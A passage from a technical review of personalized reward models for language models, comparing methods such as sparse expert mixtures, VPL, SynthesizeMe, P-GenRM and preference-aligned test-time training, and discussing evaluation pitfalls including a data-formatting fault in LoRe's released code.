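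One test used Reddit questions from four broad subject areas and trained five experts without subject labels. The penalties raised the share of an expert's top prompts belonging to a single area from 61% to 85%, but overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, slightly below the single-reward baseline's 70.7%. Another test used 20 experts on a sample of a large mixed preference dataset. The sparse mixture scored 83.8%, the conventional mixture 84.8% and the baseline 83.5%. The experts specialised in areas such as competition mathematics, summarising and harmful requests, though some were near duplicates, including three that handled requests for advice.

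These are kinds of prompt rather than taste, so reweighting them would not obviously help with personal preferences. To test this, the researchers froze the experts and updated the router on 50 examples for each of the seven RPR attributes. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points, to 72.1%, while the conventional mixture gained 9.6 points. Five examples produced a gain of about 14 points.

The gain is large partly because the models scored well below 50% on attributes such as humour and creativity before adaptation. They scored this low because the general preference is the opposite. The simplest remedy is to reverse the single-reward baseline's ranking for those attributes. The third column below shows the accuracy this would give, calculated from the published results with the direction chosen in hindsight. The fourth column shows HyRe, which adapts the weights of 20 reward models.

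| Backbone and training data | Single reward | Single reward, reversed where below 50% | HyRe | Conventional mixture | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, large mixed dataset | 45.2% | 72.6% | 49.5% | 53.5% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, large mixed dataset | 43.7% | 75.3% | 47.9% | 65.9% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3B, LMArena | 62.9% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 78.7% | 79.2% |

In the main experiment, the sparse mixture does no better than a single score with a plus or minus sign. Much of the headline gain therefore reflects the mixture's ability to reverse a ranking. It can do this with non-negative weights because its experts point in sufficiently different directions, but Eldagla and colleagues did the same with one signed weight. With the larger backbone, the mixture beats the reversed baseline by about 5 points, which is better evidence that combining experts helps. On LMArena, a dataset of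 choices between chatbots' answers, HyRe does slightly better than the mixture.

The test on individual users is smaller, with five simulated PersonalLLM users and 50 examples each. After adaptation, the sparse mixture reached 94.1%, compared with 92.4% for the single-reward baseline and 93.7% for HyRe. The researchers also trained language models on rewards adapted for creativity and for scientific rigour. An AI judge preferred the results to those of general training by 53% to 45.5% for creativity and by 52% to 44.5% for rigour. With 200 prompts, each lead is only about one standard error. None of these tests used the choices of identifiable real people.

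### What each design costs

The table compares the designs with a personal linear head, using the sizes from the experiments. The comparison applies when the system has already scored the answer for one user and must now score it for another.

| Design | What developers train | Stored for each user | Extra work for another user's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal linear head | 4,096 weights per user | 4,096 numbers | 4,096 multiplications |
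| ArmoRM's heads with user weights | 77,824 shared weights | 19 numbers | 19 multiplications |
| Adapter with a shared half | One half for everybody and one half per user, in 64 matrices | 8.4 million numbers | A full pass, about 8 billion multiplications per token |
| CoPL | The graph network, a gate and nine small adapters per adapted matrix | One user embedding | A full pass, about 2 billion multiplications per token |
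| Sparse mixture | 20 linear heads and a router | About 400,000 numbers for a personal router | 20 multiplications, plus about 400,000 once per prompt |

The sparse mixture's personal router takes little compute to run but is about a hundred times larger than a personal linear head. A developer could instead keep the shared router and store 20 adjustments per user, though Wang, Mu and colleagues do not report testing this.

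Adapters that vary by user are by far the most expensive to serve, and a poor embedding alone does not justify them. Developers can instead train one adapter for everybody, jointly with the shared reward functions and on data that identifies the raters. They then freeze it, much as Barreto and colleagues did with the whole backbone, so every answer still needs only one pass.

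## Conditioning one model on a user's past choices

The designs described so far store fitted numbers for each user, which the system has to refit as the user makes more choices. A developer can instead train one model for everybody and give it evidence about the user, usually a few past choices, each time it scores an answer. The system then needs no fitting for new users and can use a new choice as soon as it is recorded. Each score takes more computation, and the amount depends mainly on the form of the evidence.

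| Evidence about the user | Extra work to score the same answer for another user |
|---|---|
| A vector computed from past choices | One pass through a small network |
| Embeddings of the past choices | One pass through a small transformer |
| A written persona and examples in the prompt | A full pass of the backbone over the prompt and answer |
| Past choices that a judge reasons about in writing | A full pass, plus several hundred words of generated text |

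### Compressing the choices into a vector

Poddar and colleagues built variational preference learning (VPL) around an encoder that compresses a user's past choices into a vector z. Variational reward factorization also uses an encoder, but to produce weights on shared reward functions, whereas VPL feeds z to the reward model itself. It works in three steps:

1. A frozen language model turns the two answers in each past choice into embeddings, which the system computes once and stores.
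2. A small network combines the embeddings of each pair, and an attention layer merges the pairs. The result is a bell curve for each entry of z, with a mean and a variance.
3. The reward model's backbone embeds the new answer, and another small network turns that embedding and z into a score.

Because z enters after the backbone, all users share the expensive pass. Training minimises

loss = − Σ log σ( r(x, chosen answer, z) − r(x, rejected answer, z) ) + β · KL( q(z) ‖ N(0, I) ).

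Here q(z) is the set of bell curves for the user, N(0, I) has mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much q(z) differs from N(0, I). The penalty discourages the encoder from giving each user an arbitrary code that fits only the training data. A dimension with mean 1 and variance 0.25 adds 0.82β to the loss, and one with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing.

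On the UltraFeedback data with two opposed users, VPL was 76.4% accurate with Llama 2 7B and 74.7% with GPT-2. With four simulated users and GPT-2, it was 61.5% accurate, compared with 53.5% for the single-reward baseline. The users' past choices came from a fixed pool of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. An encoder can learn what each answer to 16 questions reveals about a user, so these results apply best to a service that gives everyone the same short survey.

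Poddar and colleagues also flipped some of the labels in the past choices at test time. VPL still beat the baseline when a quarter were flipped. When half were flipped, the labels carried no information and accuracy fell to the baseline's level, which shows that the model had learnt to use the labels.

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL does not always learn this. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in every past choice to simulate a user with exactly opposite tastes. On a toy dataset about pets, the mean of z changed sign, as it should, with a 3-billion-parameter backbone. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, z stayed the same, so it held no information about the user.

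Statisticians call this failure posterior collapse. The penalty in the loss is lowest when everyone gets the same z, and a strong backbone can already predict many choices from the answers alone, so training may never find a use for z. The table shows Kim and Kim's accuracy figures on UltraFeedback variants:

| Model | Two users, 3B | Two users, 8B | Four users, 3B | Four users, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
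| Single-reward baseline | 62.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.4% | 62.7% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 63.3% | 63.7% | 61.6% | 62.2% |

VPL's accuracy is never more than 0.3 points from the baseline's. With four users, no dimension of z varied between users. With two users, about 90% of the dimensions varied but accuracy still barely changed, so a vector that differs between users does not necessarily help the reward model. The baseline's 62% accuracy implies that both users agree on many of the pairs in this data, unlike in Poddar and colleagues' version, so any personalized model has less to gain here.

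Kim and Kim's fix adds a loss term that trains the model to flip the sign of z's mean and keep its variance the same when the choices are reversed. It also changes how z is built and how it enters the score. Training with the 8B backbone took 23.9 GPU-hours, compared with 23.8 for plain VPL, so there is little reason to use plain VPL.

### Attending to each past choice

A single vector may lose detail from a long history. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) keeps the past choices separate. Its model, GPO, is a small transformer that takes embeddings as inputs instead of words. Each input for a past answer joins the answer's embedding x to the group's preference y for it. New answers have a zero in place of y.

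In training, the procedure picks a group, splits its data at random into m context points and n − m targets, and maximises

Σ log p( y_i | x_1, …, x_n, y_1, …, y_m ), summed over i from m + 1 to n.

The prediction for each target can use the context points but not the other targets, and the order of the context points does not affect the predictions. A trained GPO adapts to an unseen group without changing any weights.

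Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on opinion surveys, where y is the share of a group that picks each option. They gave it 15 or 20 examples from each unseen group and measured how close its predicted shares were to the real ones. GPO scored 7.1% higher than the next best method on US demographic groups and 8.4% higher on countries. The main alternative, a whole language model fine-tuned to learn from examples in its prompt, took about 4.7 times as long to train. A language model without this fine-tuning made worse predictions with the examples in its prompt than with no information about the group.

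Predicting survey answers is easier than scoring free-form answers because the options are short and many groups answer the same questions. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) adapted GPO to preference pairs by embedding both answers together and predicting which one the user chose. The transformer has only about a million weights, so it adds little computation to the backbone's. But this version compares answers instead of scoring each one, so best-of-16 takes 15 comparisons even as a knockout tournament. Like VPL, it did worse than the single-reward baseline on real people's choices.

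### Writing a persona into the prompt

Ryan and colleagues' own method, SynthesizeMe, describes the user in words. It has three steps:

1. A language model looks at the user's past pairs, reasons about which answer the user would prefer, and makes a prediction. The procedure keeps the reasoning only where the prediction was right. It tries ten random subsets of the choices and keeps the reasoning that best helps to predict other choices by the same user.
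2. From that reasoning, the language model writes a persona in a single call.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the procedure runs ten more trials to find the past choices that work best as examples.

The persona and examples then go into the prompt of a reward model or an AI judge (a language model that predicts which of two answers the user would prefer). For a user with seven past pairs, the twenty trials can take up to 140 calls to the language model. This work happens once per user and is repeated only when the history has grown enough to justify it. The longer prompt adds computation on an ongoing basis, because the backbone has to process the user's text before it can score an answer.

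To test the method, Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. They kept only users with at least five pairs of answers, prompts that a language model rated as open to personalisation, and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. Gains on this benchmark should therefore be larger than gains on ordinary requests.

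| Model | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge without user information | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| AI judge with persona and examples | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| Single-reward baseline | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Reward model with persona and examples | 69.7% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

The persona and examples make the AI judge more accurate, but a reward model trained on everybody's choices is more accurate than that judge without using either. Adding them to the reward model raises accuracy slightly on Chatbot Arena and lowers it slightly on PRISM. All these differences are within the confidence intervals, which are about 5 points either way on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for AI judges.

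The persona may matter less than the examples. With the 70B judge, examples alone gave 62.0% on Chatbot Arena, the same as the full method, while the persona alone gave 53.7%, less than the judge scored with no user information. With the 8B judge, however, the persona alone accounted for most of the gain, provided it came from instructions tuned on the larger model.

PRISM's participants had written down what they wanted from an AI, so Ryan and colleagues checked the personas against these statements. A language model judged 56% of the 70B model's personas to be a strong match for the right person, but it also judged 46–47% of personas to be a strong match when they were paired with a random person. Much of a typical persona would therefore suit almost anyone. The main advantage of a persona over a vector is that users can read and correct it.

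### A judge that reasons before scoring

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that writes a new analysis for every request. The prompt contains three of the user's past choices and any preferences the user has stated. The judge describes the user, lists weighted criteria, and then scores each answer against them. The criteria and their weights depend on the request. When one PRISM participant asked for music recommendations, helpfulness had a weight of 30 and factual accuracy 20. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, the weight of accuracy rose to 25, and the judge added openness to philosophical discussion with a weight of 15.

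The judge first learns to imitate analyses written by OpenAI's o3 model. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for scoring the user's chosen answer higher, plus up to 0.5 for reasoning that covers the user's preferences. A last stage adds progressively harder pairs. With an 8B backbone, imitation alone gave 66.8% on Chatbot Arena and 57.1% on PRISM, below the single-reward baseline's 67.2% and 63.3%. The full training gave 72.7% and 65.3%.

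It is uncertain how much of this lead comes from knowing the user. Versions of P-GenRM that used one, two, three and four past choices scored 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5% on Chatbot Arena, so the history does affect the result. But the single-reward baseline generates no reasoning, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues do not report results for a judge trained in the same way without a user history. That comparison would separate the effect of reasoning from that of personalisation.

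P-GenRM can also spend more computation on each score. Beforehand, the developer embeds the written analyses of many users and groups them into 50 clusters, each with a central point called a user prototype. When a request arrives, the system generates m separate evaluations from the user's own choices. It then finds the nearest prototype, takes the n most similar users, and evaluates the answers from their preferences too. The final score is

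s = (1/m) Σ (scores from the user's own choices) + (1/n) Σ (scores from similar users).

| Own evaluations | Similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | Time for the Chatbot Arena test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% | 14 min 16 s |
| 8 | 4 | 74.3% | 67.5% | 18 min 22 s |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% | 23 min 5 s |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% | Not reported |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% | Not reported |
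| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% | Not reported |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging several evaluations. Replacing eight of a user's own sixteen evaluations with eight from similar users adds about another point. But evaluations from similar users alone predict a person's choices worse than the single-reward baseline does, especially on PRISM. The formula gives similar users' evaluations half of the final score, even when those users are few or not very similar. A smaller weight, tuned on held-out choices, might work better.

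The benchmark has 1,338 Chatbot Arena pairs in all, so even the basic version took at least 0.6 seconds per pair on eight A100 GPUs. Twenty-four evaluations took only 1.6 times as long as one, because the system can process the user's prompt once and generate text in parallel. The increase would be larger on servers with no spare capacity for parallel work. SynthesizeMe with a fine-tuned 8B reward model took 24 minutes and 10 seconds in the same comparison and reached 69.8%. Its reward model generates no text when scoring, so most of that time was probably spent creating the personas.

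Zhang, Lin and colleagues also claim good generalisation to users with little history, based on a question-answering dataset called LaMP-QA. Each result measures how well a judge's ranking of six language models agrees with a reference ranking produced by other language models. P-GenRM's average lead over the much larger Qwen3-235B is 0.019, while the smallest possible change in the agreement score for a single ranking of six is 0.057, so the results are very weak evidence for the claim.

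Higher accuracy may not produce better answers either. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that reward models 20 points apart in accuracy led to almost identical output quality. With generators of 3 billion parameters or more, putting the user's history in the generator's prompt beat every method that used a reward model. This uses the same history and is much simpler, so developers should try it before paying for a reasoning judge.

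### What a model learns from choices in its prompt

A user's history can improve a model's predictions even if the model doesn't learn what the user likes. For example, the topics of past questions may help predict the next choice regardless of which answers the user preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a label-reversal test in *Using Context Is Not Enough* to distinguish learning a user's preferences from using other information in the history.

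Researchers trained reward models on backbones of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, with four of the user's past pairs in the prompt. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of those pairs and left the rest of the text unchanged. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could check what the new labels implied. They kept a swap only if every simulated user who fitted the new labels would prefer the opposite answer in the target pair. Every prediction that had been correct should therefore have changed.

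On average, only 14% changed. A model that ignored its context would change none, and one that guessed at random would change half.

The models did make some use of the context. With the smaller backbone, on the data with two opposed users, accuracy on the training pairs was 48% without the past choices and 97% with them. On new pairs, however, the model that used them reached only 53%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts such as the questions asked earlier. Memorisation would fit these figures well, since a particular set of four past questions can identify a training example and therefore its right answer.

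Telling the model to attend to the labels did not solve the problem. With this instruction in both training and testing, the share of changed predictions rose from 7% to 9% on the two-user data but fell from 21% to 8% on the four-user data.

These results come from small models and simulated users, and the test did not cover SynthesizeMe or P-GenRM. A large judge that reasons in writing may well follow the labels better. But *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* also reports that off-the-shelf language models struggle to work out preferences from feedback in their prompts. Adding history to a generator's prompt raised ROUGE-1 by about 3 points, but this does not contradict that finding. ROUGE-1 counts words shared with the user's own text, and a model can pick up a user's vocabulary without knowing which answers the user rejected.

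A model may predict held-out choices more accurately with a user's history than without it and still not have learnt the user's preferences. Developers should therefore also test it with the labels in the history reversed. With real users, nobody knows the correct answers after a reversal, but if the scores hardly change, the labels are having little effect.

### Turning the choices into a weight update

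The methods that fit user weights don't have this problem. The penalised regression for new users represents each choice as the chosen answer's scores minus the rejected answer's, so reversing a label reverses that choice's influence on the weights. To fix the problem in a model that adapts as it reads the history, Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose preference-aligned test-time training, which gives the model this same property.

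The method changes one weight matrix, W, in every sixth layer of the backbone. In each of these layers, a list of internal activations k represents the whole answer at its last token, and the layer multiplies k by W. Let k_i⁺ and k_i⁻ be the activations for the chosen and rejected answers in past choice i. The user's matrix is

W_u = W_0 + η v Σ_i (k_i⁺ − k_i⁻)ᵀ,

where W_0 is the shared matrix, η is a step size, and v is a direction that the model derives from the scoring head and that tends to raise the score. For a new answer with activations k, the layer's output becomes

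W_u k = W_0 k + η v Σ_i (k_i⁺ · k − k_i⁻ · k).

The output for the new answer moves in the direction v if the answer resembles the chosen answers more than the rejected ones. Suppose there is one past choice, η is 0.5, and the new answer's similarity (the product k_i · k) is 0.6 to the chosen answer and 0.2 to the rejected one. The output moves by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2 times v. If the label is reversed, the output moves by −0.2 times v.

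Ordinary fine-tuning needs backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affects the error. Here the objective for one past choice, −vᵀW(k_i⁺ − k_i⁻), is linear in W, so its gradient is −v(k_i⁺ − k_i⁻)ᵀ whatever the value of W. The forward pass has already computed v, k_i⁺ and k_i⁻, so the system can update W with only multiplication and addition. Backpropagation is still necessary in the original training, which adjusts the shared weights so that these updates are useful.

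For a single layer, Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove that reversing every label exactly reverses the update's effect on the gap between two answers' scores. The prediction changes only when that effect is larger than the shared model's original gap. If the shared model scores one answer 0.3 points higher and the update from the user's history subtracts 0.5, that answer ends up 0.2 behind, but with the labels reversed it ends up 0.8 ahead. If the update subtracts only 0.2, the answer stays ahead either way. In the label-reversal test, 78% of the correct predictions changed, compared with 14% for models with the choices in the prompt.

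The accuracy figures below are for the 1-billion-parameter backbone:

| Model | UltraFeedback, two users | UltraFeedback, four users | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reward baseline | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| Preference-aligned test-time training | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

Scoring a batch of 32 samples took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the backbone and dataset. That is 1.7 to 1.8 times faster than putting the choices in the prompt and 6 to 10 times faster than fine-tuning for each user. After the update, removing the past choices from the prompt has almost no effect on accuracy.

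The formula implies two further savings. All of a user's updates in a layer share the same v, so the system can store one list of numbers per adapted layer instead of a matrix. The user's weights apply only at the last token of an answer, so scoring the same answer for another user should require recomputing only that token.

One weakness is that every past choice adds its full difference, even if the model already predicted the choice correctly. Fifty similar choices would therefore push the weights fifty times as far as one. In logistic regression, by contrast, a well-predicted choice has little effect. All the experiments used four past choices, so a longer history might need a smaller step size or an average instead of the sum.

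Meta Reward Modeling, which adapts only a few weights on shared reward functions, ranks second on all three datasets with this backbone. On the two-user data, it achieves most of the top method's improvement over putting the choices in the prompt. Both methods use the labels to change weights, which seems to matter more than the particular update they use.

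## Testing whether the per-user part improves predictions

Reversing the labels in a user's history shows whether a model responds to them, but not whether it predicts choices better than a model that treats all users alike. A plural reward model can beat its baseline because of better embeddings, more careful tuning or a quirk of the data, and readers can't distinguish these gains from personalisation if a paper reports only the final accuracy.

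### Five sets of predictions for the same choices

Eldagla and colleagues separate these causes by scoring the same held-out pairs with a series of models. A full test needs five:

| Model | What it draws on | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | Nothing from this dataset | The starting point |
| Single-reward baseline | Everybody's pooled choices | Against the pretrained model: the value of training on this dataset |
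| Population direction alone | The plural model with every personal part set to zero | Against the baseline: the effect of the fitting procedure |
| Plural model with another user's weights | A randomly chosen stranger's choices | Against the user's own weights: whether the weights are specific to the user |
| Plural model with the user's own weights | The user's own choices | Against the population direction: the value of personalisation |

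Ana and Ben, who weight brevity and warmth differently, show why the last two comparisons differ. On the pair that divides them, Ana's own weights predict her choice 71% of the time, the population's weights 50% and Ben's 29%. Her weights are 42 percentage points more accurate than Ben's but only 21 points more accurate than the population's. Comparing a user's weights with a stranger's is a sensitive test for individual differences, but it overstates the practical value of personalising, because no service would use a stranger's weights. The decision to personalise should rest on the comparison with the population's weights.

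The population direction and the single-reward baseline are worth testing separately because their accuracy can differ a lot, even though each gives every user the same score. In one of Eldagla and colleagues' fits, ordinary logistic regression on the pooled choices reached 57.6% on PRISM and 64.9% on Community Alignment, while the population direction reached 63.3% and 70.5%. Neither score uses information about the individual, so the difference must come from how they were fitted. Anyone who compared the full plural model only with that logistic regression would probably have credited personalisation with those five or six points.

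### Keeping training text out of the test

In PRISM, a participant's opening prompt could produce four rated answers, which make six preference pairs. Suppose the ratings are 90, 70, 50 and 20, and a random split puts only the pair rated 90 and 20 in the test set. The training data then includes two pairs in which the first answer wins and two in which the last one loses. The model can get the test pair right by memorising these results, even if it has learnt nothing that applies to new answers.

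Eldagla and colleagues avoid this in Community Alignment by holding out whole turns, with 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. Holding out whole conversations is stricter, because the prompt for a later turn includes the earlier turns. When many people judge the same prompt, developers should hold it out for all of them. Otherwise the answers in one person's test set may appear in another person's training set.

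When tuning the penalty, every configuration should also start from the same randomly chosen point. Eldagla and colleagues did this because they found that the starting point alone moved validation accuracy by about 3 points either way, while neighbouring penalty settings differed by about 0.1 points. With different starting points, the search would have selected a penalty because its run had a lucky start.

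Small gains are easier to measure if both models predict the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on a share d of n pairs, the standard error of a small difference is roughly √(d/n). With 9,010 held-out pairs and disagreement on 5% of them, the standard error is 0.24 percentage points, so a gain of half a point would be barely detectable. Pairs from the same person are not independent, so a developer should check the standard error by resampling whole users.

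Eldagla and colleagues spent less than $15 on GPU time to compute embeddings for their whole project, including discarded runs. Fitting the plural model to 200 users took about three minutes on an ordinary processor.

### The common comparison on PRISM and Reddit TLDR

Cai and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on real people's choices. They split the users into seen and unseen halves in 20 different ways and averaged accuracy over users. The Reddit TLDR column below is for the version with 150 labels from each seen user and 50 from each unseen user.

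| Model | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model, older embeddings | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Pretrained reward model, newer embeddings | 60.3% | 64.4% |
| Single-reward baseline | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe with an AI judge | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.6% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| SynthesizeMe with a fine-tuned reward model | 64.4% | 68.1% |
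| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.3% | 69.7% |

On PRISM, no earlier personalized method beat the single-reward baseline. On Reddit TLDR, LoRe and GPO beat it by half a point, which is no larger than the variation between splits.

The 65.3% that Cai and colleagues highlight for their method, Meta Reward Modeling, slightly overstates its advantage because it comes from the newer embeddings, while the baseline appears to use the older ones. With the older embeddings, Meta Reward Modeling beats the baseline by 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit TLDR. Fitting one score to everybody's choices had already added 4.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, to the pretrained model, so on PRISM the pooled data added about ten times as much as the personal method.

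Even that half point may come from better starting weights rather than per-user weights. Cai and colleagues compare the pretrained model, the baseline and the full model, but they don't test the population direction or another user's weights.

### Removing the personal part of a fitted model

Eldagla and colleagues supply the missing comparisons with a method they call Reward Basis Decomposition. It writes each user's weights as

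w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everybody and δ_u is the user's personal part. If V holds the shared reward functions, Vw̄ is the population direction and V(w̄ + δ_u) is the user's complete reward. The fit minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus

λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ · (average over users of ‖Vδ_u‖²).

The two penalties let a developer restrain the personal parts without restraining the shared part. Setting every δ_u to zero after fitting gives a single reward model for all users, and any resulting loss of accuracy measures how much the personal parts contributed.

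They first applied the method to 200 English-speaking Community Alignment users with a median of 225 preference pairs each. The pretrained reward model was right on 64.0% of held-out pairs, and the full plural model was 3.0 points better. Setting the personal parts to zero lowered accuracy by 0.07 points (about six of the 9,010 held-out pairs), which is less than the 0.19-point spread across runs, so essentially all of the gain came from the population direction.

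Eldagla and colleagues checked whether a strong penalty had produced this result by suppressing real differences between users. The tuning had chosen λ_δ = 10, the largest value in its initial search, so they repeated the fit with nine values from 0 to 16. The contribution of the personal parts stayed within the noise at all of them, including zero. They also found no gain when they looked separately at the 141 users with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250.

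To test predictions for new users, they fitted the shared functions and the population's weights to 140 people, froze both, and learnt only δ_u for the other 60. The population's weights alone predicted 66.6% of these users' choices.

| Labelled pairs from the new user | Accuracy with personal weights | Change from the population's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
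| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

Adaptation lowered accuracy at every number of labels tested. The drop at five labels is no larger than the variation between the three runs, so it is weak evidence that early adaptation reduces accuracy. The four results together are better evidence that adaptation doesn't help.

The result was similar on PRISM, which has far more people and fewer labels from each. Across 1,029 users, a user's own direction predicted that user's choices no better than another user's direction did. The population direction still reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for the pretrained model.

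However, the population direction is specific to its dataset. The one fitted to PRISM scored 59.8% when tested on Community Alignment, below the pretrained model's 63.6%. So a developer who decides against personal weights still needs preference labels from the people the system will serve.

### Planting a preference to check the method

A null result is informative only if the method would have detected individual preferences if they existed. Eldagla and colleagues checked this first on the simulated users from their test of negative weights. In one run, a single shared direction correctly predicted 52.2% of held-out pairs, while each user's own direction correctly predicted 91.1%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On both real datasets, this difference was about zero.

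Simulated answers might be easier to tell apart than real ones, so they also planted a preference in PRISM's own embeddings:

1. Choose a direction in the embedding space, either at random or one associated with a trait such as confidence or fluency.
2. Remove whatever the real pairs reveal about preferences along that direction.
3. Divide the users into two groups, and add a preference for the direction in one group and against it in the other.
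4. Fit the model with 15 pairs per user and see whether it recovers the difference.

Held-out accuracy was 54% with nothing planted and 83% with a planted component half as long as the typical difference between two answers' embeddings. In the version with a random direction, users' personal directions scored 88% and a single shared direction scored 57%. PRISM's few labels per user are therefore enough to find a difference of this kind.

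But the planted difference is very large. On average, a random direction captures about 1/64 of the length of a vector with 4,096 numbers, so the planted component was about 32 times the usual size. Everyone in a group also had the same planted preference, which let the users pool their labels. Real differences could be much weaker and less neatly grouped. The control doesn't show how weak a difference the method could detect, but planting smaller and smaller components until the method fails would.

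### A formatting fault in LoRe's code

LoRe had seemed to be the main exception on PRISM. Bose and colleagues reported that it reached 71.0% accuracy for both seen and unseen users, compared with 62.5% overall for their single-reward baseline. Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code and found a fault in how it prepares the data.

The code stores the chosen answer as plain text but the rejected answer as a list. When it converts both to text for the backbone, the chosen answer might read "Try the soup" and the rejected one "['Try the pasta']". The embeddings reflect this difference, so the model can identify every rejected answer by its brackets and quotation marks. The held-out pairs contain the same cue, so the usual check for overfitting doesn't reveal the problem. All the shared reward functions also converged on the embedding direction that distinguishes answers with brackets from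 those without.

Held-out accuracy was about 98% when a fault gave the two answers different formats. After Eldagla and colleagues gave both answers the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, roughly the level of the pretrained reward model. They also fixed a separate error, in which the code took its reference direction from an internal layer of the backbone instead of from the reward model's scoring head.

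It is unclear how the fault produced the published 71.0%. A single linear score is enough to detect brackets, so the fault should have pushed the single-reward baseline towards 98% too, but Bose and colleagues' baseline scored only 62.5%. Eldagla and colleagues say that Bose and colleagues, in private correspondence, attributed the discrepancy to the preprocessing. As of early December 2026, Bose and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction or reply. Until they do, the 71.0% should not count as evidence for personal weights. Cai and colleagues' rerun, in which LoRe scored 63.0% against a baseline of 64.4%, is a better guide to how LoRe performs on PRISM.

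LoRe's lead on Reddit TLDR also shrank when other researchers ran the comparison. With 150 labels per seen user, Bose and colleagues reported 66.5% for LoRe and 63.7% for the baseline, a gap of 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues obtained 68.6% and 68.1%, a gap of 0.5 points. Both scores were higher than in the first comparison, but the baseline improved more. It is not known whether the formatting fault affected the earlier Reddit figures.

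A simple test for faults of this kind is to assign the labels "chosen" and "rejected" at random before any preprocessing, then run the whole pipeline. Held-out accuracy should be close to 50%. LoRe's released code would have scored far higher, because the brackets depend on the label. If the code randomises the labels after formatting the answers, the brackets no longer match the labels and the test misses the fault.

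### Positive results with real people

Some experiments do find a benefit for real users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 PRISM participants two years after they had given their ratings. The researchers had used those ratings to train two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chat model, one on everyone's pooled choices and one that also learnt an embedding for each participant. Each embedding was a weighted mix of shared components, much like user weights on shared reward functions. The participants talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two trained versions, the original model, and one with a description of the participant in its prompt.

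| Model | Picked as best after the first answer | Rating relative to the original model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training accounts for about three-quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. The remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant, but the difference in first-answer choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The two trained models also ranked too close to separate after whole conversations.

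This is direct evidence that personalized training can please the people it was meant for, although the benefit is small. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the personal embeddings, because the two models also had different training objectives. Giving some participants a stranger's embedding, or the generic one that the model uses for unknown users, would have isolated it. The experiment tested chat models, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models.

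Kirk and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-4o simulating each participant. When it ranked the transcripts of the real conversations, it recovered the broad order of the models but put pooled training ahead of personal training. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time. Simulated judges evidently can't measure a benefit this small. The human study paid participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes each, or about £5,500 in total. A developer about to personalise a large service could afford that.

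*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found clearer individual differences by asking language models to imitate particular raters. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 judgements on conversations from the HH dataset. Of these annotators, 21 judged helpfulness and 21 judged harmlessness, so some judged both. They could prefer either answer or call the pair neutral. The language model received up to eight of a rater's past judgements, in some versions with the rater's spoken explanations, and predicted that rater's verdict on new pairs. Its accuracy was up to 9.9 points higher with these examples than without them.

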